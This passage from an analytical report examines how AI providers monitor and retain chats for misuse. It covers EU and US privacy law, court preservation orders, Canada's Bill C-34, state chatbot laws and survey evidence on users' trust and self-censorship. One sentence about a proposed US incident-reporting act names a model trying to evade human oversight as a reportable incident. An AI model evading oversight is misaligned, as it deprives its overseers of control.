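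The provider also learns less from its mistakes. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, it said stored traffic would help it reduce false flags. Under EFS, Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on the stored text, and its staff cannot read it. Anthropic has no direct way to find out which alerts were false unless customers report them.

Undetected misuse is even harder to measure because Anthropic's staff cannot audit the unflagged conversations in a customer's storage. Anthropic could still plant test cases, or have a slower model audit a sample and report only the totals, without staff reading any customer's text.

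### Moving the cost to the customer

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud company for storing, writing, reading and transferring the data. For plain text, the storage bill should be small. If a company's staff and software send and receive a billion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, that comes to 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost less than $3 a month. Screenshots, large files and repeated copies of long documents could raise the cost a great deal, but it would probably remain far below the price of using the model.

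The people who investigate alerts are much more expensive. If a company receives 20 alerts a day and each takes half an hour to investigate, it needs ten hours of skilled work every day. A large bank already has a team for this, but a small medical practice does not, so its alerts may go unread. Gogia says zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. In his view, Anthropic's original rule gave the provider enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI's design gives the provider an alert and leaves the customer to investigate. EFS brings Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

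Anthropic replies that many customers asked for this. They said human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing false flags, but the reviewers had to be their own staff. Some of these customers handle privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports, and already have staff with the training and clearance to read them. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. This is good evidence of what large regulated firms want, but it is little evidence of what firms without a security team want.

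### Why consumers have no equivalent

OpenAI designed PSP for eligible enterprise and API customers, and Anthropic offers EFS to organisations. Consumer apps already store conversations, and few people have a cloud account where they could keep a monitoring log.

Even if they had one, the division of work would fail. A business can investigate an employee or a thief, but the only person behind a consumer account is usually the suspect. An alert would warn that person and leave nobody to investigate. A police referral over violence also depends on a careful reading of what the user wrote. A reviewer who saw only a category and severity could not tell whether the user was planning an attack or writing a novel.

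Some consumer products use confidential computing. Meta built Private Processing so that AI could summarise people's WhatsApp messages without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to them. Apple and Google run comparable systems, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These systems are designed to process a request privately, which is a different task from searching months of conversations for misuse.

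A provider could combine the two by keeping consumers' conversations encrypted and letting an attested program release one to a reviewer only when it found strong evidence of danger. Staff would then be technically unable to browse unflagged chats, which today are protected mostly by access rules. A reviewer would still read the conversations that the program flagged by mistake, and because serious violence is rare, the users wrongly flagged would far outnumber the people planning an attack.

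## What privacy and communications law allows and requires

People whose chats are in an encrypted log still have privacy rights, and a court can order whoever holds the key to open it. In the European Union, a provider needs a legal justification before it stores or analyses anyone's chats. The United States has no equivalent federal rule, and most disputes there are about who else may see the chats afterwards.

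### Finding a legal basis in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any chat that a company can link to a person. Scanning, storing and reading a chat all count as processing, and each purpose needs a legal basis under Article 6. A provider can rely on its contract with a user to keep their chat history, because the user wants to return to old conversations. Searching the same history for misuse is a separate purpose, which the contract does not automatically cover.

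A business customer normally decides why the data in its traffic are processed, and the provider follows the customer's instructions. If the provider analyses that traffic for its own safety purposes, it becomes a controller for that analysis and needs its own legal basis.

Providers cannot rely on consent to catch offenders, who would refuse it. Nor can they rely on a legal duty, because no EU law orders them to log chats to find misuse. That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest* explains that a company must meet three conditions: it must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it.

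#### The interest and the need for the data

The interest has to be lawful, precise and present. Preventing fraud, or stopping attacks that use customers' stolen credentials, is specific enough, but "AI safety" would probably be too vague. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so both trigger-based and continuous monitoring should pass this step.

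They differ more on necessity. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that processing is necessary only if no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the company's aim just as effectively. A provider that keeps only flagged chats can meet this standard fairly easily, because a reviewer cannot check a flag without the text.

A provider that keeps all chats for 30 days has to show that flagged text, counts and embeddings would not work as well. This is hard to show because, in the published experiments, neither Magnet nor the monitor built by Brown and colleagues depended on a full log. The better argument is that a full log lets investigators trace victims and re-examine old requests after they learn of a new attack. A regulator could accept that argument for espionage or extortion and still reject it for advertising spam. The provider would also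 have to justify the 30 days, which Anthropic has not done publicly.

#### The balance

In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million conversations a day, the benefit of flagging 855 of the 1,000 daily cases of misuse has to be weighed against the roughly 5,000 innocent conversations that the two classifiers also flag.

| Held after 30 days | Store of all chats | Store of flagged chats only |
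|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 billion | About 176,000 |
| Cases of misuse | 30,000 | 25,650 |
| Innocent conversations | Nearly 3 billion | About 150,000 |
| Innocent conversations per case of misuse | About 100,000 | About 6 |

The full store contains 4,350 cases that the classifiers missed, or one in every 690,000 conversations. It also supplies context for the flagged cases, but the provider has to justify the intrusion on everyone else whose conversations are stored. The European Data Protection Board coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. According to the National Law Review, the board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), cautions that some security measures involve extensive and possibly intrusive analysis of what people write, which affects the balance between the provider's interests and those people's rights.

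The store of flagged conversations affects far fewer people but may affect each of them more. It holds 150,000 innocent conversations marked as suspicious, and those are the ones that staff may read. A provider would struggle to justify keeping wrong flags for years, however little else it stored. Deleting a conversation soon after a reviewer dismisses the flag would help.

Safeguards also affect how intrusive monitoring is. A full log that staff cannot open, that is kept only briefly and that is not used for training may intrude less than a smaller one that many employees can browse. I expect a regulator would be more willing to accept continuous monitoring with these safeguards, though the provider would still have to prove first that it is necessary. Users can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

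### Sensitive data and storage limits

People tell chatbots about their health, religion, politics and sex lives. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing such information unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban.

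On a strict reading, this is a serious problem for a store of everyone's chats. There is an exception for explicit consent, but a provider could not make monitoring depend on each user's agreement. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. A store of only flagged chats has the same problem on a smaller scale, and so does a classifier that processes a medical question and immediately deletes it. Since a strict reading would threaten even the scanning that nearly every provider does, regulators have good reason to look for a more workable one. The case concerned data that Meta combined for personalised advertising, and a court might be more sympathetic to monitoring for safety.

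The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for the purpose, but it sets no maximum number of days. Google and OpenAI must therefore justify their retention periods of 55 and 30 days. If a provider's investigators almost never open text older than two weeks, its access records would be evidence that it keeps the text too long.

#### The proposed change

EU governments want to make the legal basis clearer. On October 21, 2026, they agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system. Monitoring could plausibly count as operating one. Because the article refers back to Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a provider could still face a challenge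 over whether the monitoring is necessary and whether the interests of the people monitored outweigh the interests it serves.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments chose to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Under that position, a provider could not rely on a narrower definition to take its logs outside the law. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* that narrowing the definition would create "massive loopholes". The Digital Omnibus is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

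### Bans on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A provider that chooses to monitor all its traffic does not violate Article 8.

It is also unclear how far the act covers chatbots, because it protects services that carry or host information supplied by their users. A saved prompt fits that description fairly well, but the model's answer comes from the provider's own system. A law ordering providers to log everyone's chats would face a further obstacle in rulings such as *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), where the Court of Justice rejected the general and indiscriminate retention of phone and internet records to fight crime.

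The ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, sets Europe's rules on scanning private messages. These rules cover messaging services, which EU law defines as services for exchanges between a limited number of people. They probably do not apply to a conversation with a model that involves only one person, but they might apply to a group chat that several people share with a chatbot. A temporary exception allowed messaging services to scan for child abuse images, and lawmakers extended it in 2024 to April 3, 2026. Ordinary chatbot monitoring never relied on that exception and depends on the GDPR instead.

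#### When Europe requires a report

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones. If a saved chat counts as hosted information, the duty could have applied in a European version of the Tumbler Ridge case once staff read the conversations, although lawyers would argue over whether the conversations revealed enough to raise that suspicion.

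In the Meta case, the court held that a private company cannot normally claim helping the police fight crime as its own legitimate interest, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A provider with a legal duty to report does not need to rely on that interest. Nor does a provider responding to an immediate danger to life, since Article 6 separately allows processing that protects someone's vital interests. A provider that reports a fraudster on its own initiative has a weaker legal basis.

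The insurer AIG objected to a similar distinction between fraud prevention and criminal offences in the European Data Protection Board's draft, calling it artificial and saying it would cause serious operational problems. The two do overlap for an AI provider, because the log that helps it remove a scammer is also evidence that police would want. But a provider has a stronger legal case for keeping text to protect its own service than for keeping it in case the police ask.

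### What the AI Act's code asks for after release

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon have signed it.

The code calls for signatories to keep gathering information about a model's risks after release. Its suggested methods include user feedback, incident reporting channels, watching public forums for patterns of use, and privacy-preserving logs and metadata analysis. It also lists filtering prompts and answers as a possible safeguard. Providers can choose their methods, so neither trigger-based nor continuous monitoring is compulsory. A provider that stored nothing could still follow the code, though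 it would have to learn about misuse in other ways.

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents involving harm connected to their models to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports do not replace a call to the police about a particular user. A provider with no record of an attack would have trouble working out what its model had contributed, so it has a reason to save text once an incident comes to light.

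### American law on disclosure

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store communications may reveal about their customers. It does not restrict how long they keep those communications. Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computing, so it is debatable whether it covers chatbots. However, OpenAI's policy on government requests follows the Act's structure.

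The act has an emergency exception. A provider may, but does not have to, give the authorities the content of communications if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If OpenAI's managers had believed in June 2025 that the Tumbler Ridge user posed such a danger, the exception would have let them call the police.

The legal basis for reporting less urgent crimes is weaker. The act lets a provider disclose content about a crime if it found the content inadvertently, but a company that runs classifiers to find crime can hardly claim that. It would probably rely on users' agreement to disclosure in the terms of service, or on a separate exception for protecting its own rights and property. Either might cover reporting a scammer, but neither is as clear as the rule for threats to life.

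Broad monitoring terms may also unintentionally weaken the act's protection of chats. Part of the act protects text that a company stores or processes for a customer only if the company has no authority to access it for other purposes. If the terms let staff read chats for safety reviews, someone seeking the text could argue that this part no longer applies. A provider with no technical means or contractual right to read unflagged chats could answer that argument more easily.

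Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with a separate company, OpenAI Ireland. According to OpenAI, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge, and police from other countries generally have to go through diplomatic or similar channels. The emergency exception applies to both companies. A German police force investigating a fraud could therefore wait much longer for the text than one trying to prevent a murder, and a 30-day log could expire before then unless the force first obtained a preservation order.

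### Wiretap claims

The federal Wiretap Act bans the deliberate interception of communications in transit. A person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's service, so OpenAI can argue that it took part in the conversation and did not intercept it. Users have also accepted terms that mention monitoring.

Courts have usually treated access to a message as interception only if it happens during transmission. A program that searches stored chats a week later is therefore less exposed to a wiretap claim than a classifier that scores each message on arrival. Trigger-based and continuous monitoring both use classifiers that score messages on arrival, so choosing trigger-based monitoring does little to reduce this risk.

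The provider's legal position is harder when users reach its model through another business, because someone who types into a shop's help window may not know that the words go to an AI company. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several companies' customer service lines sued over a Google AI tool that processed their calls. A federal judge let the case go ahead because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, and the plaintiffs did not have to show that it had done so.

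Other Californian rulings have treated a provider as an extension of the business that hired it, much like a tape recorder. Judges who follow the reasoning in *Ambriz* give as much weight to what the provider could do with the data as to what it does. A log that the provider keeps for its own safety work looks like a separate use, while a log in the business's account that the provider's staff cannot open is easier to describe as the business's own recording. The simplest protection is for the business to tell people about the logging before they type.

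### Child abuse images and the Fourth Amendment

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, the provider has also had to preserve the contents of the report for a year. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

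Under the same section, providers do not have to monitor users or search for such material, so those that scan uploads do so by choice. A company that searches can therefore have more duties than one that does not, because without searching it would be unlikely to learn of anything it has to report.

Congress had a constitutional reason not to require providers to search. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally apply to searches by a private company, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, courts consider how far the authorities directed or encouraged the search and whether the company was pursuing its own aims. If a statute forced every provider to search private chats for crime, defendants could argue that each search was the government's and needed a warrant, and a judge who agreed might exclude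 the evidence. A duty to report what the company has already found is legally safer. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court held that such a duty did not turn AOL into a government agent.

#### Why it matters who read the chat

The Fourth Amendment also limits what the police may do with a report. If a company's employee has already read a conversation, officers can generally read it without a warrant, because the private search ended the user's privacy in it. They need a warrant to search much further than the employee did.

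Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only a provider's software has checked. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them before the company reported them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had allowed a similar search in *United States v. Miller* (2020), partly because such matches are so reliable.

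A classifier's score for violent intent is far less reliable than a match with a known image, so the argument in *Miller* would be much weaker. Human review before a referral therefore removes false flags and gives the police a firmer legal basis for reading what the company sends. With a continuous log, that basis covers only the conversations that the reviewer opened. The police would normally need a warrant to read the rest of a user's history, even though the provider's software had analysed all of it.

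### How a safety log becomes evidence

A court can order a provider to keep users' text beyond its planned retention period. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

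The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, temporary chats and ordinary API traffic. Very few of those users had anything to do with the dispute. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. It also excluded API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to save. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

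Exposure to court orders is perhaps the clearest legal difference between the two designs. If OpenAI had stored only flagged API traffic, a freeze on deletion would have affected far fewer people. The plaintiffs wanted a sample of ordinary chats, which only a continuous log provides. A provider that promises to use its log only for safety is bound by that promise, but a judge can still order it to preserve or disclose the log.

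Removing names from logs reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, because people often identify themselves in the text. Keeping logs for a shorter time helps more. If logs are deleted after 30 days, an order exposes about a month of past conversations, plus any new ones recorded until the order ends.

### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

The law protects some conversations, such as those with a doctor or lawyer, even when a record of them exists. OpenAI's chief executive argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that chats with AI deserve the same protection. He proposed exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to life. A privilege with those exceptions would restrict courts and police more than it would restrict OpenAI.

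American courts have not created such a privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare material about his defence and later shared it with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that prosecutors could use the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and answers and to disclose data to third parties, including the authorities.

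The last reason connects privilege to monitoring, because if a provider reserves the right to read and report chats, the other side may quote those terms in court to dispute a user's claim of privilege. A law firm has a better claim to confidentiality if its contract bars the provider's staff from reading its text. But stricter storage terms alone would not have made Heppner's chats privileged, because he was not communicating with a lawyer.

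A Michigan court reached the opposite result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare, and the judge refused her former employer's request for the records. He applied a different rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A person generally loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and typing it into ChatGPT did neither. Because the two courts applied different rules, their decisions conflict less than the results suggest, and neither protects a user who simply confides in a chatbot.

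### Laws on reporting threats since Tumbler Ridge

Canadian law already allowed OpenAI to contact the police about Tumbler Ridge. Canada's private-sector privacy act permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The debate since the shooting has been about whether to require such disclosure.

The Canadian government responded by introducing Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and direct it to write guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP, Canada's federal police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not require providers to report threats.

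That is a lower bar than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk, because a reviewer can reasonably suspect a risk without knowing when an attack might happen. If such guidelines had existed in June 2025, OpenAI would have found it harder to defend its silence by pointing to the lack of imminent planning, even though guidelines are not binding the way a duty is.

#### What the Canadian bill would mean for the two designs

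Bill C-34 expressly does not require services to search proactively for harmful content, with a possible exception for technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material, so it does not require continuous monitoring. Under another clause, however, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This would require software that recognises such statements in real time, but the software would not need to keep a log.

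The bill is similarly uneven on storage. A social media company that takes down content inciting violence would have to preserve it for a year, but the bill has no matching clause for chatbots. Its exemption for private messages also covers social media but not chatbots. A threat sent privately to a friend on social media would therefore fall outside the company's duties, while the same threat typed to a chatbot would trigger an interruption.

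Chatbot companies would also have to give the commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to include any criteria they use to decide whether to contact the police, how many reports they made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, but it would still provide some of the details missing from OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals.

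Employees could send the commission information about a company's safety measures and ask it to keep their identities confidential. The clause might help a regulator learn of a disagreement like the one inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge user, though perhaps too late to prevent an attack.

The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public, can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have enough users to meet a threshold the government has yet to set. It would probably cover ChatGPT but not a bank's private use of an API, so it has little bearing on the dispute over business logs.

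#### Objections and progress

DLA Piper (2026) reports that a company could face a penalty of 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is higher. For the most serious offences, criminal fines could reach 5 percent or $20 million. An Epoch Times article about the bill argues that unclear duties and penalties on this scale would give companies strong incentives to sacrifice users' privacy to avoid any risk of breaking the law. This worry is fair for the interruption rule, which carries penalties, but weaker for police reports, which the bill leaves to guidelines.

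The Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill engages. British Columbia's attorney general said in June that the bill fell short of what the province wanted, and in September she asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but he did not make clear whether he meant the existing bill.

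By early December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on the Safe Social Media Act and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the decision to leave dozens of key issues to later regulations. The bill leaves the threshold for calling the police to be set later, so its passage alone would not establish what providers must report.

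#### American states

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed or able to act as a friend or partner. All twelve require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to threats of harm to others, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. The central requirement is to refer the user to a crisis service. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* adds that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a way to escalate cases with severe or recurring signs. To notice recurring signs, a provider needs some record of earlier chats, but a count of past flags would be enough.

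PYMNTS reports that a federal proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. The listed incidents are about what models do, so the bill would not obviously require companies to report a user's threat, such as a plan to attack a school.

California's proposed PAUSE Act would go further than the existing state laws by requiring human review. A chatbot would have to stop responding after repeated statements that reasonably suggest an intention to harm oneself or others, and it could resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill, which would make this form of trigger-based monitoring compulsory, was before a state Senate committee when Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* described it. If a rule like this applied worldwide, and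 a tenth of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who expressed suicidal intent each week in 2025 triggered a pause, moderators would have 120,000 cases to review each week. At five minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about 250 full-time reviewers.

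## How monitoring affects users' and customers' trust

People can respond to monitoring by typing less, switching services or carrying on as before. Their opinions of monitoring are a poor guide to which they will choose, so it helps to consider opinion surveys separately from evidence of behaviour.

### What people say

Users on average doubt that their chats are private. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). The statement "My chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private" scored 40 on average, and one about having privacy concerns over ChatGPT conversations scored 64. Most respondents (82 percent) classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but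 less sensitive than phone calls.

Many people don't know what happens to their AI chats. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 American adults whether they knew six facts, including "Human employees can review your chats". Forty-three percent knew none of the six, and only 25 percent knew that the authorities could subpoena chats. Just 14 percent mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo offers a rival private chat service, so it benefits from alarming results. None of the six facts concerned automated scanning for misuse or companies' voluntary reports to the police.

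Support for such reports can be high even among people who distrust the companies. Two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Logic, a Canadian business news site, surveyed its subscribers and asked, "Do you support the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence?" Of those who responded, 77 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 13 percent were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). Fewer than 1 percent "greatly" trusted technology companies with their personal information.

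These answers are compatible, because a legal duty takes the decision away from a company that respondents distrust. But the article does not give the number of respondents, and subscribers to a business publication are not typical Canadians. The question also left out the word "imminent", so some of the 77 percent may have wanted a much lower threshold than OpenAI's.

### What people do

Chatbot use has grown despite these doubts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. The Next Web (2026) reports that 71 percent of the 5,119 people in the same survey agreed that AI would make their personal data less secure.

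People also keep telling chatbots sensitive things. Tran and colleagues found that 47 percent of the users they surveyed had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 27 percent had used it for mental health support. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist.

People may keep using a service they don't trust if they can't afford an alternative, so continued use shouldn't be read as approval. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders seeing their chats, but participants tended to feel that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Some had turned to a chatbot because therapy cost too much.

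*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, found that participants who knew a lot about data practices were not consistently more worried about their privacy or more protective of it. Their options for protecting it depended on the tools the company gave them, such as temporary chats. Earlier research summarised in *Beyond PII* (2025) found that few users used these controls and that many misunderstood what deleting their data would do.

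Usage figures also miss people who keep using AI but share less with it. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing firm Exploding Topics, 65.8 percent said they would not reduce their use of AI over privacy concerns, though some might be more careful. A user who stops mentioning a drinking problem but keeps asking for recipes still counts as an active user.

### Does known surveillance change what people ask?

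Researchers call this kind of self-censorship a chilling effect. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency. In the best-known measurement of the effect, *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then read less on Wikipedia about topics that might attract the agency's attention.

He chose 48 articles that matched terms the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". To check that readers saw these topics as sensitive, he asked 415 people to rate them, for example on whether they would delete their browser history after reading about one. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review of the study, reports that the articles received 81 million views in total between January 2012 and August 2014.

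A simple comparison of average views before and after June 2013 could mistake an existing decline for an effect of the revelations. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits a separate trend line to each period. In simplified form, the number of views in month t is

views = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀),

where t₀ is June 2013 and D is 0 before that month and 1 after it. The coefficient c measures the sudden jump or drop, and d measures the change in the trend. Penney found an immediate drop and a lasting change in the trend. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives the drop as nearly 30 percent, and the Signpost review as over 30 percent.

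The evidence for the immediate drop is stronger than the evidence for the long decline. The study counted only views from desktop computers, and readers were gradually moving to phones, which could explain part of a long decline but not a sudden fall in one month. Views of a "safer" group of articles about American security forces fell much less, according to The Standard. The size of the effect is less certain, since an earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a drop of only 5 percent.

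The chilling effect could be weaker for chatbots than for Wikipedia. Wikipedia readers had learned of secret government surveillance, while a chatbot provider monitors its own service and passes very few conversations to the police. Many chatbot users also don't know about the monitoring, so it can't deter them.

Chatbot users reveal more than people who only read, because they describe whole situations, often under their own account, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often considered this riskier than using a search engine, and some worried about surveillance and criminalisation. One participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared being reported for expressing political dissatisfaction. Providers say they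 report violent threats, and neither fear involves one, but people censor themselves according to what they believe a company does.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research in which personal legal threats and certainty of government surveillance caused more self-censorship than laws did. If chatbot users react similarly, news of an arrest like the one in Florida would lead more people to censor themselves than a change to a privacy policy would.

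Even a small effect could matter. In 2025, 1.2 million ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent each week. If publicity about police referrals led 5 percent of them to say nothing, that would be 60,000 people a week, even though OpenAI does not normally refer such cases to the police. Whether silence harmed them would depend on whether they spoke to someone else.

Outsiders cannot repeat Penney's Wikipedia study for chatbots because it relied on public view counts for each article, and no chatbot provider publishes equivalent counts of sensitive questions. A provider could run a similar study with a tool like Clio by counting conversations on sensitive topics before and after a well-publicised arrest.

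### The reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 disclosure

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in a long post about mental health that it refers some threats to the police. Al-Sibai collected the reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

Some critics objected mainly to police involvement, arguing that sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis often makes things worse. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop people from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get the police to raid that person's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that defence lawyers often write about crimes and need confidentiality. Others expected the monitoring to expand under political pressure, even though OpenAI excluded self-harm from its referrals at the time.

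Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, replied that critics had brought this on themselves, because people who sued OpenAI over what unwell users did should have expected it to monitor users more closely. The article is good evidence of what the objections were, but it quotes a selection of online posts, so it can't show how many users shared these objections or changed their behaviour.

#### Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers

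Al-Sibai noted that the disclosure seemed to contradict OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently called for chats to be as confidential as a talk with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. In September, Altman argued that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits when they can speak openly, and that people now take the same questions to AI. He also said OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private even from its own employees.

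He made exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the gravest risks, including violence and a massive cyberattack. Teenagers would get less privacy. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

An exception for threats does not by itself invalidate the comparison with doctors and therapists. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that American rules already let them break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality and learns of a threat by listening to a patient, while OpenAI has no such duty and screens everyone's chats by machine. OpenAI also had its own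 interest in the protection Altman wanted, since it was then resisting publishers' demands for ChatGPT logs.

### When a provider knows about a danger and does nothing

Supporters of referrals argue that inaction destroys trust too. People were at least as angry at OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge as they had been in August 2025, and their anger after Tumbler Ridge led to lawsuits, an apology from Altman and a proposed law. The Logic's survey suggests that some people who distrust technology companies still want them to report threats.

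This supports acting on what reviewers have already read, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, more than it supports collecting more text. A provider that monitors more learns of more threats and can be blamed for not acting on them.

There is no good measurement of which loss of trust is larger. Pew's survey ended on February 23, less than two weeks after the shooting, so it provides little evidence about the effect on ChatGPT use. Overreporting mostly harms users whom few others hear about, while a missed attack is public and has named victims, so a company that responds mainly to public anger will tend to report too much.

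The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a proposal to make companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. Mike German, a former FBI agent, objected that police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. If he is right, requiring these reports might reassure people without making them much safer, and they would probably stop feeling reassured once the police failed to follow up on a report in time.

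### How businesses reacted to the 30-day rule

Businesses had more power to act on their objections than consumers did. On June 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule, Reuters reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Reuters was citing The Verge, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other.

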